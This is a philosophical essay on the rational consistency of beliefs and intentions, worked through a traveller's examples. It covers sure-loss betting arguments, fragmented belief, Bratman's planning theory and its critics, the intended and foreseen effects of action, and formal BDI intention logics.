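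Lennertz interprets settling on a number as acceptance in Bratman's sense, and adds that someone who switches back and forth repeatedly while making a decision defeats the purpose of accepting anything, because she becomes too divided to deliberate and act. This limit seems reasonable. Nora can book a late table and ask Paul to come early without being fickle, because she keeps each assumption for as long as the plan requires it. She would be fickle if she changed her forecast for the train with each phone call.

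### Deciding one thing at a time

As with the tickets on her connection, Nora is certain to lose money on these two only because she decides about each one separately. Rabinowicz calls this being disunified.

A warning would not be enough to protect Nora, as Rabinowicz shows with an argument that Skyrms devised for Lewis's strategy. Suppose she knows about both calls, and knows that the bookmaker will make the second one however she answers the first. While she is booking the table, she can predict that she will later buy the ticket on a punctual train. Refusing the first ticket would not prevent that, and if the train is late, as she is assuming, the first ticket gains her 10 euros whatever else she buys. So she buys it, even though she can foresee the whole loss.

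Nora can protect herself by making a single decision about both calls, or by making sure that her separate decisions fit together. Rabinowicz calls constraints that make separate decisions fit together "safeguards". He applies the idea to credences and preferences, but it extends naturally to assumptions. As a safeguard, Nora could use one price for a late train in all her plans. She could keep both assumptions as long as she didn't rely on them when betting.

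Rabinowicz thinks someone would need "artificial blinkers" to lose money when all the offers arrive together. Because decisions are harder to unify over time, he concludes that exploits that take place over time give people stronger reasons to adopt safeguards than the classic Dutch books do.

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that the fault lies in deciding about the tickets separately. If Nora could decide about both together and doesn't, she has ignored some of her options, which Levi considered irrational whether or not she loses money. The exploit would then count against how she decides and give her no reason to change her assumptions.

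Rabinowicz replies that nobody considers every available option, since we could always describe a choice in more detail or extend it further into the future. He suggests two more modest requirements. The options a person considers must cover every possibility, and if one of them is worse in every case than something else she could do, she must consider at least one option that is better than it in every case. Nora meets both requirements by considering buying the ticket on a late train and not buying it. Refusing both tickets is better in every case than buying both, but not better in every case than buying this one. The reply seems right about people who have many things to decide, but it has less force once Nora knows that both calls are about the same train.

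### Belief and the question at hand

*Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* (Weatherson 2005) ties belief to the choices a person faces. Roughly, a person believes *p* if adding *p* to what she supposes would not change any preference that matters now. More exactly, for all relevant options A and B and every relevant condition *q*, she must consider A at least as good as B given *q* if and only if she considers A at least as good as B given *p*-and-*q*. The relevant options are those she could really take and takes seriously, and the relevant conditions are, roughly, claims that she is considering or that could affect her choice.

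Without these limits, hardly anyone would believe anything. Weatherson imagines a bet that wins him eternal life in paradise if a statue waves back at him and loses him a penny if it doesn't. He would take the bet, but he would turn it down if he supposed that the statue would not wave. Because nobody is offering the bet, he can still believe that statues don't wave.

Some beliefs make no difference to any practical choice. For these, Weatherson counts believing and not believing as options too, and stipulates that a person prefers to believe an eligible proposition if and only if her credence in it is above one half. He can then prove a restricted closure principle:

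*Whenever p, q and their conjunction are all open or salient, and a probabilistically coherent agent believes both p and q, she also believes p-and-q.*

The proof has two parts. Because she believes *q*, she prefers believing it to not believing it, and because she believes *p*, she still has that preference given *p*. Her credence in *q* given *p* is therefore above one half. Her credence in *p*-and-*q* given *p* is the same, so given *p* she prefers to believe the conjunction, if it is eligible. Supposing *p* changes none of her relevant preferences, so she also prefers this without supposing *p*. In the second part, Weatherson shows that the conjunction is eligible by adding the two suppositions one after the other. Supposing *q* changes no relevant preference, and neither does then supposing *p*, so supposing both changes none.

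Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.7 that her hotel used to be a bank and 0.7 that the restaurant's owner comes from Nice. The two claims are independent, and neither affects her plans. If she considers each claim but never their conjunction, the closure principle does not apply, and she can believe both claims without believing the conjunction, in which her credence is only 0.49. The principle applies again if her sister asks whether both are true. Nora now prefers not to believe the conjunction, but given that the hotel was a bank, she would prefer to believe it, since her credence in it would then be 0.7. Because supposing that the hotel was a bank changes her preference, she no longer believes that it was. For the same reason, she no longer believes that the owner comes from Nice. Closure holds again because she has lost both beliefs.

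Weatherson compares drawing out consequences to cleaning a bathroom, which needs doing but may rightly wait for other jobs. He is stricter about the preface paradox, and says that writers who doubt the conjunction of their claims should regard some of those claims as only probably true. He allows that travel-guide writers should perhaps write only what they believe, but observes that they seldom write modest prefaces. On his view, Nora's aunt should either have more confidence in her guidebook or believe less of it.

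His account also explains why the bookmaker's second call should fail. Harry and Louise are running for a train that is probably a local, which they want, but might be an express, which would carry them past their stop. They have the same evidence and the same credence, say about 0.9, that it is a local. The wrong train would delay Louise by only a few minutes, so she gets on, and she believes that it is a local. It would make Harry miss the start of his daughter's football match, so he waits for the next train. He would get on if he supposed that this one was a local, so he does not believe that it is.

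Nora's credence that her train will not be late is 0.7. While she is writing to Paul, she can believe that it won't be late, because she would give him the same time without that belief. Then a bookmaker offers her a ticket for 90 euros that pays if the train is not late. She would buy it if she took that for granted, but at a credence of 0.7 she prefers to refuse, so she stops believing that the train won't be late. She can hold the belief in one plan and drop it in another, but she cannot come to believe that the train will be late while her credence that it won't be stays above one half.

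Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, no longer thinks that belief must adjust like this. He describes Stubbie, who uses a Melbourne street directory for hiking and simple supply-and-demand models for difficult economic forecasts. Stubbie knows he has excellent reasons to be more flexible, but he really does hold these beliefs, and his fault is irrational stubbornness. A traveller who was equally stubborn within each of two plans would buy both tickets on the train. The exploit would then be a fair criticism of her, because she keeps relying on an assumption in a decision it doesn't suit.

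### Separate compartments

In Weatherson's theorem, all of a person's plans are based on a single coherent set of credences. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker suggested that people may instead store their beliefs in separate compartments and use different compartments on different occasions. The beliefs within each compartment are consistent and logically closed, but the person does not combine beliefs from different compartments.

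Lewis reports that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan 2021) works out the example in detail. In Egan's version, Lewis would point across the street if someone on Nassau Street asked him the way north, and along the track if someone asked him on the train. No single consistent map explains both answers, but each makes sense on a different map.

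Egan also describes a friend whose television went off in a power cut, and who went upstairs to check his email on the computer instead. The friend knew that computers need electricity, and would have said so at once if asked, but he failed to use that belief when deciding what to do.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn the idea into a decision theory. They represent a person by a table that lists types of situation and gives a coherent credence function for each. In any situation, she should maximise expected utility using the function listed for it. For example, two people might both be able to spell "dreamt", but only one can think of an English word ending in "mt" when asked. The other has the information about spelling for writing an essay but not for solving the puzzle.

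Compartments give the bookmaker a better opportunity than Nora's precautions did, because the credences now differ between situations. On Nassau Street, the bookmaker sells Lewis a 90-dollar ticket that pays 100 dollars if the street runs roughly east–west. On the train, Lewis thinks that the track runs north–south and that the street is parallel to it. If his credence in each claim is at least 0.95, his credence in both is at least 0.90. Because this compartment is closed, he also concludes that the street does not run roughly east–west, and he pays another 90 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he is certain to lose 80 dollars. Closure within each compartment makes the bookmaker's job easier, because he needs to sell only two tickets, both on the same question.

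Stalnaker would reply that each of Lewis's actions may still be rational, because each serves his ends and follows from a coherent view of the world, even if no single view guides them all. That is a fair defence of the separate purchases, but it doesn't improve the overall result for Lewis. Elga and Rayo's theory also applies to the choice of what to think about next. Rationality often requires people to connect parts of what they believe, but never requires them to see every logical consequence.

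Aaron Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, does not refer to anything psychological. Elga and Rayo take no position on whether their tables correspond to separate parts of the mind. The bookmaker doesn't need to know whether they do, because he only has to find out where Lewis will buy each ticket.

### What it costs to join them up

Merging two compartments can take a lot of work. If someone's beliefs are built from twenty simple statements, a truth table for all twenty has 1,048,576 rows. Dividing the statements into two compartments of ten requires only two tables of 1,024 rows each. Elga and Rayo cite the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who argued that creatures like us cannot search all our memories each time we act, and need a small, fast store that holds only some of them.

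Compartments may also have advantages. Human perception produces beliefs immediately and is sometimes wrong, and Elga and Rayo credit Egan with the suggestion that creatures that form beliefs this way might not manage without compartments. If all of a person's beliefs were joined together, one misperception could affect everything she did before she could correct it.

Under the earlier rule, a person should reason further only when the expected improvement is worth the effort. If Nora has thirty plans under way, they form 435 pairs, and spending a minute comparing the assumptions in each pair would take her more than seven hours. If there is a one in a hundred chance that somebody will exploit a conflict this weekend and she will lose 80 euros, the checking would save her 80 cents on average. Most of the losses that compartments cause are also small and don't involve bookmakers, as when Egan's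 friend walked up some stairs for nothing.

The comparison changes if the bookmaker rings every day, because a week of successful calls would leave Nora 560 euros poorer. But even then she would not have to merge all her plans. Before paying for any ticket, she could check whether she already had one for the same train. This takes a few seconds and leaves her plans for dinner and for meeting Paul as they are.

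This check works less well when the conflict involves more than two bets, as with Nora's three beliefs about the dinner. If the bookmaker sold Lewis separate tickets on the direction of the street, the direction of the railway and whether they are parallel, Lewis would have to compare all three to notice the problem.

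## Intentions that cannot all be carried out

Nora could assume in one plan that her train would be late and in another that it would not, because she could carry out both plans however the train ran. But some intentions cannot all be carried out. Suppose her office calendar has a meeting in Paris at noon on Friday, her private calendar has lunch with a friend in Rome at the same time, and she intends to be at both. She checks her office calendar and buys a non-refundable ticket to Paris for 100 euros, then checks her private calendar and buys one to Rome for the same price. She can use only one of them, so she is certain to waste 100 euros.

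As in a money pump, each purchase makes sense given one of her intentions, but together the purchases leave her worse off than if she had bought only one ticket. The seller doesn't need to know what she intends.

But a sensible person can also pay twice, as in an example of Bratman's. Someone applies to two law schools that coordinate admissions so that nobody gets into both. Suppose each application costs 100 euros and each school has a 30 percent chance of admitting her. Since she cannot get into both, applying to both gives her a 60 percent chance of a place. If a place is worth 5,000 euros to her, one application has an expected value of 0.3 × 5,000 − 100 = 1,400 euros, and two have an expected value of 2,800 euros. She is right to pay both fees, even though at least one is certain to achieve nothing, because she can't tell which.

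Nora's two train tickets could also be a sensible precaution, like paying for both the late hotel desk and the museum tour. Suppose her client will decide on Thursday night whether to meet in Paris or in Rome, and tickets will cost 500 euros by then. If she intends to go wherever the client is, she should buy both tickets now, and she would spend the same amount as before. So we can't tell whether she is irrational from the waste alone, without also knowing what she intends.

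### Settling things early

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. Deliberating takes time and effort, so people can't leave all of it until the moment of action. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that the longer people deliberate, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions they started from. People also need to make their own activities fit together and fit with what other people do. If Nora settles on Tuesday that she will be in Paris on Friday, she can book a room and her client can prepare for the meeting.

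Her plan can leave many details open. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not decided how to get from his hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before weighing any options. Bratman calls this role of his earlier intentions a "filter of admissibility". He then compares the speed, convenience and cost of a taxi and a bus, either of which he could take after the meeting.

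The filter works only if people make their new intentions fit the old ones. Bratman therefore holds that a person's plans must be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, which he calls *strong consistency*. If Nora plans to be in Paris at noon and in Rome at noon, her plans are logically consistent, but she violates this requirement because she believes she can't be in both places at once. Bratman also requires people to fill in their plans with the necessary means.

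His requirement includes agglomeration, so Nora must also be able to carry out all her intentions together. She has time for any two one-hour errands in the two and a half hours before her train, but not for three. Desires don't have to meet this requirement. Brunero observes in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* that someone can reasonably want to go for a smoke because it is pleasant and want not to because not smoking is healthier, but she can't reasonably intend both.

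If Nora had checked the lunch in Rome against her meeting in Paris, she would not have bought the second ticket. But the wasted fare is only one example of the fault Bratman identifies, which is that inconsistent plans defeat the purpose of planning. Even if both tickets were free, her client and her friend would both be relying on her to turn up, and she would let down at least one of them. Anything else she arranged around the trip she didn't make would fail too.

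### Aims and intentions

The applicant seems to intend to get into each school, although she knows she can't get into both. If so, she violates Bratman's requirement. He replies that she intends to apply to both and attend whichever admits her, but doesn't intend to get into either one in particular. Getting into the first school is an aim that guides how she writes her application, but it doesn't rule out other options. If she intended to be at that school in September, she would have to rule out applying for a place she could get only if the school rejected her, and she would have reason to start looking for a room nearby.

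Bratman gives the same account of a video game example, which Núñez (2020) adapts in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*. A player has a gun in each hand and wins by hitting either of two targets. She can't hit both, because the game ends as soon as she hits one. Shooting at both is still clearly sensible, since it improves her chances and has no added downside. Bratman concludes that she tries to hit each target without intending to hit it. If she hits the left one, she has hit it intentionally, although she did not intend to hit it.

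Many philosophers find this hard to accept. According to Núñez, they argue that anyone who tries to do something, or does it intentionally, intends to do it. Hugh McCann raised a related objection in "Settled Objectives and Rational Constraints" (1991). Once the player has settled on hitting the left target as an objective, she works out how to hit it, acts on that plan and keeps trying, just as she would with an intention. McCann saw no good reason to treat settled objectives and intentions as different attitudes. Since she can rationally have two objectives that she can't both achieve, he concluded that she can rationally have inconsistent intentions too.

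McCann and Bratman agree that the player and the applicant are reasonable, so part of their disagreement is about the word "intention". The philosopher David Velleman, whom Brunero quotes, thinks the word is ambiguous. It can refer to a *plan-state*, where a person treats an outcome as settled, or to a *goal-state*, where she pursues an outcome without treating it as settled. Whichever word we use, the applicant would be making the same mistake as Nora if she paid a non-refundable deposit on a room near each school and relied on living in both.

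Núñez proposes a weaker rule that even McCann's supporters could accept. The usual rule forbids someone to intend two ends if she believes that achieving one would prevent the other. His rule forbids her to intend an end only if she believes that *intending* it would prevent another end she intends. Nora expects that if she intends to go to Rome, she will go, and so will not be in Paris. The rule therefore forbids her to intend both. The player has no such confidence in her shooting, so she can intend to hit the left target without believing that this intention will make her miss the right one.

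This separates the two cases without denying that the player has intentions. But the rule may permit too much. Suppose Nora forgets her trips so often that she doesn't expect that intending to go to Rome will get her there. She could then intend both trips and buy both tickets without violating Núñez's rule, although her plans would be as badly coordinated as before. Núñez does not claim that his rule should replace the usual, stronger one, which a person who relies on both trips still seems to need.

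### Consistency or reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes between whether someone has reason to hold an attitude and whether that attitude coheres with her others. Joseph Raz, in "The Myth of Instrumental Rationality" (2005), and Niko Kolodny, in "The Myth of Practical Consistency" (2008), think that only her reasons matter and that there is no further requirement to make her attitudes cohere.

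On this view, we can explain Nora's mistake without mentioning consistency. If she is going to Paris, she has no good reason to pay for a journey to Rome. If she has better reasons to go to Rome, she should give up the meeting. Either way, she has bought a ticket she had no good reason to buy, whereas the applicant had a good reason to pay each fee.

Kolodny raises three problems for those who think there is a separate requirement. One of them, the problem of extension, is how to state the requirement so that it covers the right cases. If a rule is broad enough that Nora violates it, the player seems likely to violate it too. Bratman himself grants that pursuing ends through inconsistent intentions can sometimes seem better, according to *2016 Michael Bratman* (2016), Lund University's summary of his lectures there.

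The problem of conflict is that consistency might require a person to act against her reasons. Suppose Nora has promised to be in Paris and has no good reason to go to Rome, but can't rid herself of the intention to go there. She has every reason to intend to be in Paris, but consistency forbids this as long as she intends to go to Rome.

The problem of normativity is to explain why she should care about consistency at all. If she has already responded to all her reasons for going to each city, it is hard to see what she would gain by also making her intentions consistent. Kolodny calls any remaining gain "psychic tidiness", a phrase Bratman takes up.

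Bratman's distinction between aims and intentions answers the problem of extension, at least for those who accept the distinction. The other two problems are harder, because he originally defended consistency on the pragmatic ground that people do better in general if they plan and keep their plans consistent. But a practice that is useful in general may not help in a particular case. Suppose both of Nora's tickets are fully refundable, nobody is relying on her yet, and she is sure to notice the conflict by Wednesday. Her inconsistent intentions will then do her no harm. She may still be better off with a general habit of keeping her plans consistent, but that gives her no reason to change her intentions on Tuesday.

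The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a similar objection to "rule-worship", his term for obeying a generally useful rule even when breaking it would do more good. Bratman had tried to avoid the objection in his account of when to reconsider a plan. Suppose someone who has decided to see a play arrives at the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered, she might choose a concert instead. But reconsidering takes time and may upset her other plans, so she could be better off in the long run with a habit of not doing it. Bratman holds that if her habit is a good one and she follows it without deliberating, it is reasonable for her to go to the play.

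He limits this defence to people who do not stop to deliberate. Once Nora is asking herself whether to keep both intentions this week, she can't settle the question by pointing out that a habit of consistency is usually beneficial. The sure loss of 100 euros does give her a reason to give up one of the trips, but that reason disappears if the tickets are refundable. It is also an ordinary reason to save money, which Raz and Kolodny can accept without accepting any requirement of consistency.

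### Knowing where one stands

Bratman later looked for a reason for consistency that would still apply when an inconsistency does no harm, and found it in self-governance, the capacity to direct one's own life. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) starts from Harry Frankfurt's phrase "where (if anywhere) the person himself stands". A person governs herself when her practical standpoint guides what she thinks and does. It can do this only if it is coherent enough that there is a clear answer about where she stands.

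As long as Nora intends to be in both cities at noon, it is unclear where she stands on Friday's plans. If she sets off for Paris, she acts on one intention and against the other, and neither represents her position better. The applicant's position, by contrast, is clear, because she wants to study law at one of the two schools and is content to let them decide which.

In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), Bratman argues that people normally have a reason to govern themselves in the particular case, and therefore a reason to make their intentions consistent in that case. This reason would apply to Nora even if her tickets were refundable. He says "normally" because he allows exceptions in trivial cases, tragic cases, and cases like the guidebook author's preface.

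Kieran Setiya objects that this creates reasons too easily, and his argument concerns intentions that a person cannot change. If Nora can't give up her pointless trip to Rome, she can be consistent only by giving up the meeting in Paris. Her reason to be consistent would then become a reason to break her promise, just because she can't drop a bad intention. Bratman could reply that someone who can't drop an intention is not governing herself, whatever she does about the other one. Cancelling Paris would make Nora's intentions consistent but would not give her control of her life, so self-governance gives her no reason to cancel.

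The Metapsychology reviewer of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* finds it hard to see why pragmatic considerations are not enough without an appeal to self-governance. They probably are enough in most real cases, since conflicting plans usually do the planner some harm. They leave out cases like Nora's, where the tickets are refundable and the conflict does her no harm. But if self-governance gives her only a weak reason in such a case, Kolodny can count it among her other reasons and still deny that consistency is a separate requirement. Bratman's reply therefore works better against the charge that consistency is pointless than against the view that only reasons matter.

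Bratman's account also applies to intentions that conflict only over time. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, but later decides to fight. He never holds both intentions at once, so he satisfies a requirement of consistency at a single moment, and each choice expresses something he values. Bratman thinks that the man governs himself at each moment but governs himself less over time than if he had kept to his first decision, because he has broken the connections between his earlier and later plans.

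### Consistency borrowed from belief

A rival explanation is that inconsistent intentions are irrational because they involve inconsistent beliefs. Philosophers call this view *cognitivism about practical rationality*, and Gilbert Harman, Velleman, Jay Wallace and Setiya have defended versions of it. The simplest version relies on what Brunero calls the *Strong Belief Thesis*, that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Nora then has three beliefs that can't all be true: that she will be in Paris at noon, that she will be in Rome at noon, and that she won't be in both.

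If the thesis is right, the earlier betting argument about outright beliefs applies to intentions too, without anyone having to put a price on an intention. Nora's three beliefs have the same structure as her beliefs about Paul and Quentin coming to dinner, so they expose her to the same kind of sure loss at any threshold above 2/3. The thesis also distinguishes her from the applicant, who has only a 30 percent chance at each school and so does not believe of either school that she will get in.

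The main objection is that people can intend things without believing they will succeed. Brunero describes a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but has no idea whether he can. Bratman's example is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home. He knows he tends to go on "autopilot" once he is on his bike, so he does not believe he will stop. Suppose he also intends to be home by six, and knows he can't do both. His intentions conflict, but his beliefs are consistent, because he has no belief about whether he will stop.

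Harman suggested that such people intend only to *try*. Velleman would restrict the thesis to plan-states, leaving out goals that people pursue without being sure of success. Brunero argues that both replies save the thesis but make it useless to the cognitivist. The man with the log seems to be at fault if he believes that he can lift it only by bending his knees but doesn't intend to bend them. If he intends only to try, he is not at fault, since he can try to lift it with straight legs. Restricting the thesis to plan-states also fails, because the requirement applies to him even if lifting the log is only his goal.

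Velleman asks why someone who intends to be in Chicago on Tuesday evening, but has no belief about whether he will be, shouldn't also plan to have dinner at home that evening. Brunero answers that this person may sensibly book a local table in case he doesn't go. He then intends to eat there *if* he stays in town, which does not conflict with his intention to go to Chicago. He would be at fault only if he intended to be in both places.

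Brunero argues that this fault doesn't depend on believing that one will succeed. A farmer grows five kinds of fruit and each day brings four of them, chosen at random, to market. A shopper who knows this intends to buy apples, and also intends to buy oranges, plums, pears and peaches. Suppose, as Robert Audi held, that intending something requires believing only that one is more likely than not to do it. Each fruit has an 80 percent chance of being on sale, so she can believe this about each of the five without inconsistency. But if she insisted that she intended to buy all five, we would still think her irrational.

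Wallace proposed a still weaker connection, that intending to do something involves believing it possible. This avoids the problem of the cyclist, who believes he can stop at the bookshop. But it can't explain what is wrong with Nora's intentions. She can correctly believe that she could be in Paris at noon, that she could be in Rome at noon, and that she couldn't be in both.

Another difficulty concerns the order of explanation. In *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, Brunero (2005) points out that beliefs about one's own intentions are supposed to follow the intentions. People first change their minds about what to do, and their beliefs about what they intend change as a result. He makes the point against Wallace's account of the requirement to intend means, but it applies equally to beliefs about where one will be. If Nora finds that she believes both that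 she will be in Paris and that she will be in Rome, she can't use further evidence to decide which belief to drop, because where she will be depends on which trip she chooses. A cognitivist could reply that consistency of belief requires her only to drop one of the two, and leaves the choice to her reasons for travelling. That would explain why she has to change something, but only if she believed that she would make both trips. The example of the forgetful cyclist shows that someone can have conflicting intentions without such beliefs.

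## Means, side effects and what a plan commits its holder to

The cyclist's two intentions conflict, but a plan can also go wrong because something is missing from it. Nora intends to have dinner at a vineyard outside Lyon on Saturday, and has paid a non-refundable deposit of 60 euros. The only way to get there is a minibus, and she has to reserve a seat by Thursday evening. She expects the dinner to leave her tired on Sunday. She hasn't decided whether to come back on the minibus or share a taxi, but both drivers take only cash.

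Closure could mean that Nora must intend the necessary means to her plan, such as reserving a seat. It could mean that she must intend everything she expects to result from it, including being tired. Or it could mean that she is committed to anything her plan would include no matter how she filled in the details, such as bringing cash.

### An end without the means

Under Bratman's *instrumental requirement*, Nora is irrational if she intends to go to the dinner but doesn't intend to reserve a seat, while believing that she can go only if she reserves one and that she won't reserve one unless she now intends to. On Tuesday she can leave the matter open, because she still has two days to form the intention. By contrast, someone who believes a statement but not its consequence violates closure for belief at once.

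The requirement also depends on what Nora believes about minibuses, whereas closure for belief depends only on logic. And the requirement covers only steps she thinks she can control. As Beddor and Goldstein (2023) note in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, someone who intends to run a marathon needs oxygenated blood to reach her heart, but she doesn't have to intend that it does.

Intentions need not be closed under logical consequence. Someone who intends to ski at both Zermatt and Chamonix would be irrational if she didn't intend to ski at Chamonix, but police who intend to arrest whoever committed a murder don't intend that there was a murder, because they have no control over whether there was one. King William III intended to avoid war with France, but he can't have intended to avoid nuclear war with France, because he had no concept of nuclear war.

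Suppose Nora never reserves a seat, and the minibus fills up. On Friday, still intending to go, she pays 15 euros for a tasting before the dinner and 25 euros for a tour of the cellars. Both purchases would be reasonable for someone who was going. She has now spent 100 euros on an evening she can't attend, and the last 40 were already certain to be wasted when she paid them.

She would have kept those 40 euros if she had asked herself how likely she was to get there. The loss therefore depends on her letting the intention guide her spending without checking it against her beliefs. It is fair to assume that planners do this, since people form intentions partly to avoid reconsidering the same questions. But as with the two law school applications, the waste alone doesn't prove a fault, because someone might pay a deposit before she intends to go.

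### The factory and the school

Bratman's best-known example of an effect that someone expects but doesn't intend involves two wartime pilots, and Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints it. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the enemy's population and weaken its war effort. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory. He knows that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried a lot about their deaths, but has concluded that destroying the factory outweighs them.

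Both pilots believe they will kill the children, but only Terror Bomber seems to intend to. Many moral philosophers think this difference can make one bombing permissible and the other not. Bratman is more interested in the psychology and looks for the difference in what each pilot goes on to do.

Someone who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about. Terror Bomber therefore has to find out when the children will be in school and which bombs will kill them, while Strategic Bomber only has to work out how to hit the factory. Intending a result also rules out options that conflict with it. Suppose a troop movement would help the war effort but lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject it because it would ruin his plan, but Strategic Bomber can order it and still bomb the factory. Finally, someone who intends a result keeps track of it and tries again if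 he fails. If the factory burns down and the school survives, Terror Bomber has to go back, but Strategic Bomber can fly home. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* relies on a similar test, under which someone who foresees a death doesn't intend it if her action would not have failed had nobody died.

Strategic Bomber compared bombing the factory and killing the children with doing neither, and he chose the first. If he chose the whole package, it is hard to see why he doesn't intend the deaths too. Bratman answers that a person may have to weigh more before choosing than he has to pursue afterwards. This seems right, because the tests give the same results however long Strategic Bomber worried about the deaths beforehand.

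### Whether a bookmaker could use the gap

The two pilots have the same beliefs, so they would put the same price on any bet about the school. A bookmaker therefore cannot exploit the difference between what Strategic Bomber expects and what he intends.

The same is true of Nora's Sunday. If her credence that the dinner will leave her tired is 0.95, a ticket that pays 1 euro if it does is worth 95 cents to her, whether or not she intends to be tired. If someone offers her a walking tour at eight on Sunday morning for 20 euros, she can refuse because she expects to sleep through it. If she forgot this and bought the tour, she would waste the money, but only because she failed to use a belief she already had.

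She would do worse if she had to intend the tiredness too. She would have to turn down a free quiet room because it conflicted with her plan. If she slept well anyway, she would have to tire herself out, and might pay 5 euros for a dawn taxi ride to avoid being rested, even though she would happily have paid 10 euros to be rested. A planner who intended every expected consequence would sometimes pay to bring about things she would pay to prevent. So the threat of loss gives some support to intending the means, but it counts against intending all the side effects.

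### Writing the difference into a logic

Artificial intelligence researchers who wanted to design agents that plan tried to turn Bratman's theory into a formal logic of beliefs, desires and intentions. Many started from the logician Jaakko Hintikka's model of belief and knowledge. On this approach, a person believes whatever is true in every world that fits her beliefs, and intends whatever is true in every world that fits her intentions.

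The model makes intentions logically closed, because if P is true in all of those worlds and P entails Q, then Q is too. How the model treats means and side effects depends on how the two sets of worlds are related. Beddor and Goldstein illustrate the problem with Carol, who intends to get drunk. She believes that she can get drunk only if she buys alcohol, and that getting drunk will give her a hangover.

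Suppose every world that fits Carol's intentions also fits her beliefs. She gets drunk in all of these worlds, so she also buys alcohol in all of them, and the model correctly implies that she intends to buy it. But she also has a hangover in all of them, so the model implies that she intends the hangover. It even implies that she intends the Western Roman Empire to have fallen in 476, if she believes it did. If we require only that *some* worlds fit both her beliefs and her intentions, she no longer has to intend the hangover, but she no longer has to intend to buy the alcohol either.

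Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to separate intentions from side effects by whether a goal persists over time. They require the worlds that fit a person's goals to be among those that fit her beliefs, so anything she thinks inevitable must be one of her goals. But an intention is a goal that she keeps until she believes she has achieved it or can't achieve it. Suppose someone intends to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt. If the dentist offers an anaesthetic, she stops expecting pain and drops it as a goal but still pursues the filling, so on this account she never intended the pain.

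Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this works only if she might stop believing that the filling will hurt. If she always believes it, she never drops the pain as a goal, and the logic counts it as intended. In their own logic, each world is a tree whose branches are the courses of action still open to her. Every world that fits her beliefs must have a pruned copy that fits her goals, and every world that fits her goals must have a pruned copy that fits her intentions. But there may also be goal and intention worlds that don't match any world she believes possible. In one of these, she has the filling and feels no pain, so she doesn't intend the pain, however firmly she expects it. She can still use that belief when she decides to take a strong painkiller with her.

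The extra world solves the problem of side effects, but it seems to remove the instrumental requirement too. The condition doesn't distinguish an effect of the filling from a step towards it. If we added a world in which her tooth is filled without her going to the dentist, she could intend the filling and believe that she must go to the dentist to get it, yet not intend to go.

Intentions themselves are also closed under logical consequence. Rao and Georgeff keep the usual axiom that someone who intends P, and intends that if P then Q, also intends Q, and the rule that she intends every logical truth. She therefore intends that either it rains or it doesn't, along with every trivial logical consequence of having her tooth filled. They say that a weaker semantics could partly solve this problem, but they keep the traditional one. In a second paper from the same year, *Asymmetry Thesis and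 Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, they acknowledge that their first logic captures only a weak form of Bratman's asymmetry thesis. Bratman had held that it is irrational to intend something one believes one won't do, but not irrational to intend something without believing one will do it.

Beddor and Goldstein go back to the simpler model, in which every intention world fits the person's beliefs, and add a list of the options she is deciding between. Carol's list has four entries, because she can buy alcohol or not and drink or not. She intends something only if it is true in all her intention worlds *and* she can express it by picking entries from the list. "Carol buys alcohol" covers two of the entries. "Carol has a hangover" doesn't match any selection of them, so she doesn't intend it. They also require that if an option is on the list, so is anything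 the person believes to be a necessary means to it. Their reason is that people can seriously consider only a few things at once, and considering the means, unlike considering the side effects, makes success more likely.

This gives the right results for someone who never thinks about the hangover. But Strategic Bomber has thought hard about the children, and Carol might think hard about her hangover before deciding to drink. If everything she considers went on the list, she would intend the hangover. Beddor and Goldstein recognise this, and suggest leaving out anything she doesn't believe will help satisfy her desires. That seems the right distinction, but it is close to the ordinary one between means and side effects. Their logic shows that someone can consistently respect this distinction, but doesn't explain it in simpler terms.

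### Every way of completing a plan

The philosopher Allan Gibbard works out what a plan implies differently. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he imagines adding to a person's state of mind until she has an opinion on every question of fact and a plan for every possible contingency, all consistent. He calls the result a *hyperstate*. His *principle of commitment* is that someone is committed to a claim if she would accept it in every hyperstate she could reach by only adding opinions and plans, without coming to accept anything she now rejects.

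Nora could complete her plan for Saturday by deciding to come back on the minibus or by deciding to share a taxi. She needs cash either way, so she is committed to bringing some, even if she hasn't thought about it. If she firmly believes she will be tired on Sunday, every hyperstate she could reach also includes that belief, but not a plan to be tired. So this sort of closure doesn't turn side effects into intentions.

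It also doesn't require her to fill her mind with everything that follows from her plan, which was Harman's worry about closure. A hyperstate leaves nothing open, so in each one she has either accepted bringing cash or rejected it. If she accepts it in all of them, she can't consistently decide to bring none. So being committed to something means that she can't consistently reject it, even if she has no attitude to it yet.

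Gibbard uses the principle to argue that everyone, whatever she thinks people should do, is committed to there being a factual property that all okay acts have and no others do. In any hyperstate, a person has settled whether each possible act, described in purely factual terms, is okay. If we join the descriptions of all the okay acts with "or", we get such a property.

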